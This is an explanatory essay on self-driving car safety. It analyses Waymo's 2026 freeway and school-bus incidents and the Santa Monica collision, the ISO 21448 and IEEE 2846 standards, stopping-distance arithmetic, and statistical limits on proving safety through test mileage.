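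Waymo again restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incursions, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The new software was supposed to recognise these zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistants a larger role in helping cars that entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

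The November events came a little over four months later. On Route 101, the cars again entered a closure. On Interstate 280, police were instead conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic in all lanes behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

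On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest events had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections after May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but kept testing there with specialists at the wheel. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. On 18 November, the ban and the wider suspension were still in force, and Waymo's taxis were still running on ordinary streets.

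### Many versions of one situation

In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, says that engineers struggle to anticipate everything that happens in the real world and that drivers near school buses have to make judgement calls. This is true when a child runs out from behind a bus, but it is a weak excuse for the violations, because school buses run on a timetable, every state has a law about them, and Waymo's engineers had already written them into the software as priority vehicles.

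The engineers had anticipated school buses, but a bus can appear in many ways. It can stand ahead of the car, face it across four lanes or block the end of a side street. Its stop arm may be folding out, fully extended or folding back. NHTSA's letter to Waymo therefore defined four versions of the behaviour under investigation, covering buses that are preparing to load, loading or finishing, and any bus with its stop arm out. Light patterns also differ between buses, and Waymo later said it had collected data on these patterns in Austin.

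Each version also combines with whatever other people nearby are doing. If there are six positions for the bus, four stages of loading, five light patterns and five kinds of behaviour by other drivers, there are 600 combinations, without counting weather or children. Waymo's engineers could use the day in the parking lot to see how seven buses look from various angles, but they could not easily reproduce a queue of impatient commuters or an assistant in Michigan.

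Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the school district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. Drivers can stop, check and go at an ordinary stop sign, but when a school bus extends its stop sign, they must wait until it folds away. Koopman expects this kind of trouble in systems that learn to drive from examples, because school buses are fairly rare and have their own rules. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects that Waymo has been moving towards a single learned model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. She told The Verge that the violations have "all the hallmarks" of such a change. Waymo's recall report mentions only a new prediction method, which is consistent with her suspicion but does not confirm it.

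Both recall reports describe conflicts between two rules. In one, the software weighed staying stopped for a school bus against clearing the way. In the other, it weighed staying out of a work zone against avoiding other hazards. Both times it gave priority to the wrong rule. Engineers can reverse the priority in a conflict they have found, but the next conflict may involve a different pair of rules. Better recognition of construction zones would not have helped with the traffic break on Interstate 280, which had no cones to recognise.

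A broader rule would cover more cases, including some that nobody has listed. For example, a car could refuse to pass a stopped school bus until it detects that the stop arm has folded away, regardless of its predictions or what other drivers do. But a bus with a broken arm could then hold up a taxi indefinitely, and a car that mistook a parked coach for a school bus would block traffic, the problem the priority-vehicle feature was meant to prevent.

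### One driver in thousands of cars

The freeway incursions seem to have clustered on particular days, although Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November.

Suppose ten Waymo cars reach a closure in one night, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of driving in. The probability that three or more do so is about one in eight million. Three cars in one closure therefore suggest a shared cause, such as a layout of cones that the software misreads. The cars run the same software, and those that reach the same cones within a few hours receive nearly the same input. Their errors are a common-cause failure, as when healthy servers running the same model all make the same mistake.

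This also changes what a repeated offence means. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they have a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning." Koopman puts the share of human reoffenders in Austin at only 2 per cent. A ticket changes the behaviour of only the human driver who receives it, while Waymo's cars behave the same way until the company issues new software, which can change every car within days. The August release spread a defect through the fleet in the same way.

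Whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses is still in dispute. Waymo says it aims to do better than human drivers there and points to its lower overall crash rates. Koopman roughly estimates that its cars break the school-bus law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Comparing Waymo's 25 tickets with the more than 7,000 a year for human drivers doesn't show which is worse, because human drivers encounter far more buses. A fair comparison needs the missing figure for how often a Waymo encounters a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested for every car in its December 2025 letter.

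A fleet operator can narrow its cars' operational design domain until a repair is finished. Waymo did this on freeways within a day of the incursions in May. In Austin, it refused the school district's request to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the software was ready. Cummings called a pause no great burden, at about an hour and a half a day, but the district's hours add up to more than eight. Koopman points out that Waymo could have taken narrower measures, by putting safety drivers in its cars or routing them away from bus stops.

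The district could not force Waymo to comply. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, so Austin could only keep issuing tickets, and according to Pickford, Waymo paid each one on time.

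## Safety standards that say which human behaviour a car must expect

Austin's school district could act on Waymo's mistakes only after they had happened, but under two industry standards, developers are expected to work out beforehand which human acts a car has to cope with. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, describes how to find situations in which a car is dangerous even though all its parts work. IEEE 2846, from the engineering association IEEE, covers how fast and how abruptly developers should assume other people may move. Both standards were published in 2022, and neither is a law.

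### Harm when nothing is broken

The older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, rests on the assumption that a car is safe if its electronics do what the designers intended. That is not enough for a car that relies on sensors and learned software. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) lists ways a fault-free car can still cause harm. It may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with small changes in sensor input, or do something that people nearby do not expect.

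ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as a missing rule for an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a camera that cannot read the sign against a low sun. Either kind can cause harm only when a triggering condition occurs. In an earlier edition, ISO (2019) gave the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. ISO acknowledges that these weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures.

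"Reasonably foreseeable misuse", whether by the car's user or someone else on the road, can also be a triggering condition. A draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse creates a danger by itself, as when a driver wrongly believes the automation is on. Indirect misuse removes a safeguard, as when a driver who is not watching the road, like the Uber employee in Tempe, cannot correct the car's mistake.

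The standard does not cover deliberate abuse. The draft's example is a driver who uses a dummy hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the steering wheel. ISO had foreseen this trick, so the exclusion depends on the driver's intent, not on how likely the act is. A developer who wants a safe car should still plan for it. The final version does cover people who advise a car remotely, such as the assistant in Michigan whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus.

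### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car would behave dangerously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Areas 2 and 3 together roughly correspond to the failure region F, the set of inputs on which a system fails. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the car-industry standards association ASAM, developers must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown one where it behaves unsafely.

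*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the process clause by clause. Engineers first specify what the car should do and where, identify the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them, and change the design where the risk is too high. Next, they test the car in known scenarios, then estimate the risk from unknown ones. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the cars.

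Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful repair moves it to Area 1. Nobody can count the scenarios left in Area 3, since by definition nobody has identified them. Testers have to infer how many there are from how often the car still surprises them, which takes a great many miles of driving.

The process also leaves companies a lot of freedom. In the 2019 edition only the objectives were binding, and a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved them.

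### A raised hand at a green light

Suppose a developer builds a self-driving taxi that obeys traffic lights. At a green light, a police officer standing in the road holds up a palm to stop it. The specification has a gap, because it lets the taxi go on green even when an officer signals it to stop. The software may also have a performance limit, if it recognises the officer as a pedestrian but cannot read the gesture. The hazard is that the taxi steers round the officer into crossing traffic, and the raised hand is the triggering condition.

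If nobody at the company has thought about hand signals, the scenario lies in Area 3. An engineer who rereads the traffic code, or a test driver who reports a close call, moves it to Area 2. The engineers can then train the software to recognise the gesture, keep the taxi away from junctions where police are directing traffic, or have it wait and ask a remote assistant. Next, they stage the scene on a closed track with different officers, gloves and lighting. Once the taxi reliably waits, this version of the scenario belongs in Area 1.

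Other versions may still be in Area 3. After a crash, a passer-by in ordinary clothes may direct traffic until the police arrive. Two people may give conflicting signals, or a man in the road may only be waving to a friend. Suppose the taxi misreads 20 per cent of hand signals, whether or not the person giving them wears a uniform, and 70 per cent of signals come from people in uniform. If the engineers cut the error rate for uniformed people to 1 per cent, the overall rate falls to 6.7 per cent, and 60 of every 67 remaining errors involve someone without a uniform. A track test that uses only uniformed officers would miss those errors and show a rate of 1 per cent.

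Monitoring after release can uncover some of these cases, for example if the taxi records whenever it cannot classify what a person wants, but it will not record the signals it misclassifies with high confidence. A rule to wait whenever someone stands in the taxi's path would cover most cases without interpreting gestures, but it would let any prankster block a taxi.

### Limits on what other people might do

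A car does not have to predict what a person will do next if it can stay safe for any behaviour within certain limits. Under IEEE 2846, developers set these limits. Slides on the standard from IEEE (2022) describe seven basic scenarios, including following another vehicle, meeting a pedestrian who crosses against the signal, and approaching a junction where a bus hides the cross traffic. For each scenario, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit, such as a pedestrian's highest speed, a driver's longest reaction time or the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead.

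Car-following shows how this works. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains a distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. If the car does not speed up before it reacts, the safe gap is

gap = vρ + v²/2a − u²/2b.

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time and a its braking deceleration, while u is the speed of the vehicle ahead and b the maximum braking deceleration the car assumes for that vehicle. Take two vehicles at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s². If the vehicle ahead can also brake at no more than 7 m/s², the gap must be 10 metres. If it can brake at 10 m/s², the figure that IEEE's slides quote from German rules, the gap must be 18.6 metres. The car keeps this distance all the time, so it doesn't need to predict when the other driver will brake, but the gap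 may be too short if that driver brakes harder than b.

IEEE's working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard and warns that following it does not guarantee a safe car. In the slides, the limits are symbols without universal values, and a companion guide from 2024, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose the numbers. Limits on movement also do not help a car understand hand signals, since a police officer who stands still with a raised palm is within every limit on speed and acceleration.

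### A child behind a parked vehicle

A child who steps out from behind a vehicle gives a car no earlier movement from which to predict anything. What matters is whether the car can stop in the distance that remains:

d = vρ + v²/2a.

A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of vρ during the reaction time ρ, before the brakes act. It then slows at a steady rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so braking adds v²/2a to the distance. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) travels 2.3 metres before braking and 4.1 metres while braking, or 6.4 metres in all. At 30 mph, which is less than twice the speed, it needs 16.9 metres, more than two and a half times the distance.

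The child's speed matters too. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) compares the time a hidden pedestrian needs to reach the car's path with the time the car needs to get past. Suppose a child comes into view one metre from that path and walks at 1.6 m/s. She reaches it in 0.63 seconds, while a car holding 17 mph travels 4.8 metres. If the car is less than 4.8 metres away when she appears, its front gets past before she arrives. If it is more than 6.4 metres away, it can stop, but between those distances it can do neither. If she runs at 3 m/s, the car gets past only from within 2.5 metres, so the range where it can do neither more than doubles.

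### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. It was clear daylight and the road was dry. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, though an adjacent 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

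The NTSB has not given an impact speed or a probable cause. The other well-known figures come from Waymo. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports the company's statement that the car "immediately detected" the girl and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo also says that in its computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

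If the car hit the girl at 6 mph after reacting in 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², she came into view about 5.9 metres ahead, half a metre less than the car needed to stop. The table shows what would have happened at other speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

| Speed before braking | Stopping distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 6 mph |
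| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 21 mph |
| 30 mph | 16.9 m | 28 mph |

Waymo's car therefore did far better than a car driving at the legal limit would have. Riggs, who directs a programme on self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, argues in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed, and the arithmetic supports this.

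But if Waymo's figures are right, a car obeying the 15 mph limit of the neighbouring zone would have stopped in time, regardless of the assumed reaction time or braking. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225. The slower car also travels less far before its brakes act.

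Waymo's comparison with a human does not address whether a careful driver outside a school at that hour would have been going more slowly, because it assumes the human was also travelling at 17 mph. As a comparison of responses alone, it seems fair. If both brake equally hard, impact speeds of 6 mph for the car and 14 mph for the human mean that the human began braking only about 0.3 seconds after the car, which is quick for a person.

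NHTSA's notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution". The notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A child crossing between cars outside a school at drop-off time is among the easiest acts on a road to foresee. In November 2026, The Straits Times mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome.

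### Looking for acts that nobody has listed

Engineers who try to list everything people might do will mostly write down what they have already seen. Structured methods make them consider other possibilities. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) diagram how a person and an AI system exchange information, then ask a fixed set of questions about each exchange. Will the person use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it? How much does the output change if the input changes slightly?

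Larwood and colleagues invent an example in which an AI system suggests landing orders to an air traffic controller. Working through their method's questions, they find that the suggestions might change too often or take too long to understand under pressure. The controller might then stop looking at them, or accept them without understanding them. An engineer who checked only whether the suggestions were correct would miss both reactions. Larwood and colleagues do not measure how many hazards their method finds that an ordinary review would overlook.

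ISO's draft includes guidance on a related method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts take each instruction that passes through a system and ask what happens if it is missing, unwanted, badly timed or cut short. They might add a case in which the police officer at the green light cuts the instruction short by lowering the raised hand to answer a radio, and the taxi treats this as permission to go.

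Simulation can test many more situations, because a computer can vary a scene thousands of times. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual steps. Engineers start from the operational design domain, list triggering conditions, build scenarios around them and turn these into concrete tests. IEEE's slides propose using the limits on human movement to decide which values to try. This saves effort, but the tests will miss any behaviour outside the limits the developer assumed, such as a child running when simulated pedestrians never exceed 1.6 m/s.

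Researchers are also using AI to create the scenes. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), each scene is a layout of objects that a 3D simulator can run. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the program flags the scene as an Area 3 scenario and saves the layout so engineers can replay the failure. Such layouts are well suited to testing problems like clutter, narrow passages and blocked views. Hand signals are harder to generate because the simulated gestures must look real enough for the software to misread them as it would real ones.

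A flagged scene proves that a failure is possible, but the failure may never happen on a road. Engineers still need the operational profile to judge how often people create such a scene. ASAM complained that a version of ISO 21448 from before the 2022 edition gave no details on how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

IEEE's slides define a reasonably foreseeable act as one that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Whether a rate is measurable depends on how much driving is observed. Few drivers will ever see an act that happens once in ten million miles, but Waymo's fleet, which was covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, would encounter one about every five weeks. Read literally, the definition covers more behaviour as fleets grow.

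Data can help set the limits. The slides list published maximum pedestrian speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one study and 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) estimates limits from recorded traffic, but leaves out reaction times because they can't be determined from the recordings. Even perfect records would show only how often people exceed each speed, so someone must still decide how rare an act has to be before a car may ignore it.

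Carmakers, ride-service companies, suppliers, universities and governments helped write IEEE 2846. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers alone should not decide which collisions a car need not avoid, because pedestrians bear the risk, and they call for a public debate. They point out that a human driver has to defend an individual choice of speed after an accident, whereas a developer chooses for a whole fleet. German law already allows drivers to assume that adults who are not clearly impaired will follow traffic rules, but not that children will.

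Official tests can set a low standard. The child dummy in a European test of emergency braking moves at 5 km/h, and EU rules for automated cars use the same speed for pedestrians in collision-avoidance tests. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. A car may therefore pass these tests and still drive too fast to be safe on the street outside a school.

### What caution costs

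A car that made worst-case assumptions everywhere would be almost useless. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h speed limit, where oncoming traffic forced an automated car to pass three parked recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. Their moderate assumptions were a pedestrian moving at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². Their extreme assumptions combined a sprinting pedestrian, black ice and a very slow reaction.

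| Assumptions about hidden pedestrians | Average speed while passing | Time for the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Moderate | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car had to slow to less than walking pace beside each parked vehicle. A trip with ten such stretches would take two minutes longer, and the car would brake uncomfortably and probably hold up traffic behind it. Some risk would remain, because children also run, ride bicycles and jump out of parked cars. Mobileye calls it "too defensive" to assume the highest speed a human can reach, since the car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s even five metres from the parked cars.

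These figures come from a deliberately difficult street, so they are weak evidence against caution in general. Graubohm and colleagues stress that leaving a wider gap to the parked vehicles can make most of the slowing unnecessary, and that sensors at the front corners let a car see round an obstacle sooner. Cities could also remove parking spaces where children cross. Slowing down can also add little time: over 100 metres outside the school in Santa Monica, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added less than two seconds. A developer can accept that delay in the few places where children are likely to appear, even if nobody would tolerate crawling past every parked van.

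### Conditions described in human terms

All these methods describe the world in words that people use, such as "child", "rain" or "parked van". Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that such descriptions can give false confidence. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and its answers may depend on differences that people would not notice or name. Their example is an image-recognition program that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Fog makes driving hard for people but may be no great problem for a particular network, which may fail because of something that people would ignore.

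The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a program meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A test plan with separate entries for bears, dogs and snow could look complete and still miss this if every bear stood in snow. The report also explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may fail to detect that an object is new if the object differs in some other respect.

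The objection is stronger against lists of scenarios than against limits on movement. A car can slow down beside a parked van by detecting that its view is blocked and measuring the distance to the hidden space, without having to recognise a child it cannot yet see. But limits also depend on recognition once a person is in view, because a cyclist can move faster than a pedestrian. A car that cannot tell which of the two it sees could use the higher limit. Uber's software in Tempe instead treated an object of uncertain class as stationary.

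Ryan and McDermid want engineers to examine the trained network, find out where it works, and design safeguards for the conditions where it does not. They say they do not know how feasible this is, partly because someone has to translate the network's weaknesses back into conditions that a safety engineer can use. *When and How Severely* (2026) takes a modest step in that direction by measuring how much sensor noise a driving model tolerates in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. Disturbances that caused the same average error could differ in how often they caused severe errors, so the average alone was a poor measure of danger. However, people still chose and named the six scenarios.

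What engineers learn this way applies to one version of the network. Ryan and McDermid warn that retraining the network to close one gap may change which other situations it works in, and that the safety analysis and even the design of the car may then have to change too.

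## How many miles of driving would show that a car is safe

A developer can drive a car in real traffic and count what goes wrong, instead of analysing how its software might fail. Nobody then has to list what people might do, because each kind of unexpected behaviour by other road users occurs about as often as it does in real life. Counting works well for common mishaps such as dents, but deaths are so rare that a car could drive for years without causing one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

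### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile has no bearing on any other. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

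Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. A factory that tests 300 switches and finds none faulty can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 1 per cent of its switches are faulty.

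In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that a car's rate is no worse, its developer needs 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles without a death, or about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive that distance in six weeks, but a company would then have to put thousands of cars on the road before knowing whether they were safe enough.

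A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance rises to 22 per cent for a car with half the human death rate, and to 74 per cent for a car with a tenth of it. After one death, the developer needs 435 million miles in total to make the same claim, and after two deaths about 580 million.

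### Showing that a car is better

It takes much more driving to measure a death rate precisely, or to show that it is somewhat lower than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances needed for deaths, injuries and crashes at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
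| No worse than humans, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give an 80 per cent chance of showing that a car is better than human drivers if it really is 20 per cent better. If it is only 5 per cent better, the distance needed to show a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also assume that the human rate is known and fixed, though the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

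*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates of billions of miles on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters most for very safe cars. For a car 80 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. The objection barely affects the 11 billion figure, because the developer would expect about 99 deaths over that distance, and it doesn't apply to the 275 million, which doesn't use the bell curve.

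In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, part of a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes rather than deaths, which would take only about a million miles. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. Counting crashes is a practical way to catch a bad car early. But it tells us little about deaths unless the same share of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers, and a car that makes different mistakes may have a different mix of crashes.

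### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours is much harder to test for. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer would take about 342,000 years, and a thousand computers 342 years.

In their 1993 paper on life-critical software, Butler and Finelli argued that this makes such reliability impossible to establish by testing. They also considered forecasting the failure rate from how quickly it falls as programmers remove bugs, and combining several different programs. Neither method solves the problem, because the first requires engineers to extrapolate far beyond their data, and the second requires them to assume that the programs fail independently, which they cannot check.

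A road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours at 25 mph, roughly 270 times more frequent than the aviation target. With thousands of cars, a company can drive enough miles to test whether its cars meet that rate. The individual parts of a car may still be far less reliable. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, calculates that a program classifying ten images a second would have to classify 99.999997 per cent of them correctly to meet aviation's most lenient level, one failure in a thousand hours. The best classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in a hundred. A car can tolerate such errors to some extent by combining sensors and successive images, provided they are not all wrong in the same way.

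Engineers also have evidence from design reviews, similar systems and sometimes mathematical proofs. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined how much this evidence can add. It used Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives. If engineers know almost nothing beforehand, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours.

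In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as extra hours of failure-free running. Suppose engineers want the equivalent of three billion hours but can test for only 10,000. The prior evidence must then count for the other 2,999,990,000, so the test contributes almost nothing to the conclusion. They doubted that any available evidence could justify such a strong belief. For example, a proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

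Prior evidence could do more for cars, because the gap is smaller. If simulations and track tests were as strong evidence as 200 million miles without a death, the developer would need only 75 million more. Waymo produced some evidence of this kind by reconstructing fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would avoid many human mistakes, but a set of human crashes can't include the ones that only software would cause.

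### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three treats miles as independent trials of the same car in the same conditions, but a fleet's miles are not entirely independent, and its cars and conditions vary somewhat.

Deaths are not independent, because one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future therefore counts fatal crashes and gets 291 million miles instead of 275 million. A shared software fault can cause much larger clusters of deaths. Suppose each fault would lead to three fatal crashes before the company corrected it. Driving 275 million miles without a fatal crash limits how often these faults appear, but each fault causes three crashes, so the developer must drive three times as far to make the same claim about the rate of fatal crashes.

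The software also changes, and strictly speaking each new release starts again at zero miles. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so one release would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles. After five million miles without a death, its own record would show only that its death rate is below 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. Earlier miles still count for something, since most of the software stays the same and the company tests each release before using it. But the mileage alone cannot show how much they count, which requires a judgement about what changed. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, changed how its cars behaved around school buses.

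The operational profile, the mix of situations a car meets, changes when a company enters a new city or offers rides on new kinds of road. Hong, Lian and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors when that happens (*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2021). But in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo counted 94 per cent fewer crashes that deployed an airbag than it would expect from human drivers. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, said that similar results across cities strengthen the conclusions. These results suggest that skill in ordinary city traffic carries over to another city, but they do not show how the cars would do in snow, which is rare in these cities, or on freeways, where the cars have driven into closed lanes.

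### When most surprises happen only once

Developers repair the faults they find, so a car should become safer as it drives. Koopman argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the improvement may be very small if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that many rare kinds together make up a large share of all surprises. If most surprises never come back, fixing each one hardly reduces the number still to come.

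In two hypothetical places, a car meets one dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles. The first place has 50 kinds of surprise and the second has 50,000, and within each place every kind is equally common. The car's developer drives a million miles in each place and perfectly repairs every fault that appears.

| | 50 kinds | 50,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 500,000 miles | 500 million miles |
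| Surprises during the test | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds found and repaired | About 43 | About 100 |
| Surprises after the repairs | One per 74,000 miles | One per 10,020 miles |

Where there are 50,000 kinds, the engineers make more than twice as many repairs but reduce the danger by only 0.2 per cent. They would have to drive a billion miles to match the progress in the other place. A general response, such as slowing down whenever the scene makes no sense, reduces the danger there more than any single repair.

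Some real surprises, such as jaywalking, happen every day, while others may happen once in a decade. Early testing lets developers fix the failures caused by common surprises, which can make progress look fast even though the failures caused by rare ones remain. A falling failure rate during the first few million miles is therefore a poor guide to how far the rate will eventually fall.

### Estimating the chance of something new

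A log of past incidents can show how heavy the tail is. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a type not yet seen is

P(new) ≈ n₁/N,

where N is the number of incidents in the log and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 120 of 1,000 logged incidents are of types seen only once, the next incident has a probability of about 12 per cent of being new.

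We can see why by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. If the type occurred only once, it doesn't, so the incident would have surprised someone who had seen all the others. This is true of 120 of the 1,000 incidents. The estimate is fairly precise for a log of this size. If another 40 types appeared exactly twice, its standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

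The result also implies that types of incident already in the log should account for about 88 per cent of future incidents. Even if the engineers repaired every known type perfectly, they would reduce the incident rate by about 88 per cent at most. If 900 of the 1,000 incidents had each been the only one of its type, the same amount of work would reduce the rate by at most about 10 per cent.

The estimate depends on how engineers group incidents into types. If they file every mistake near roadworks under "construction zone", they will find far fewer unique incidents than if they separate closed ramps, cones across a lane and police slowing traffic. Incidents belong to the same type if a single repair fixes them all, but engineers may not know that they have grouped them wrongly until the repair fails. The estimate also counts a scraped bumper the same as a dead pedestrian, and it leaves out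 incidents that neither the car nor its passengers reported. It assumes that incidents are independent and that the fleet keeps driving in similar conditions.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's fleet is the best available test of these ideas because the company publishes enough mileage data for others to calculate crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, at least a third of them that year.

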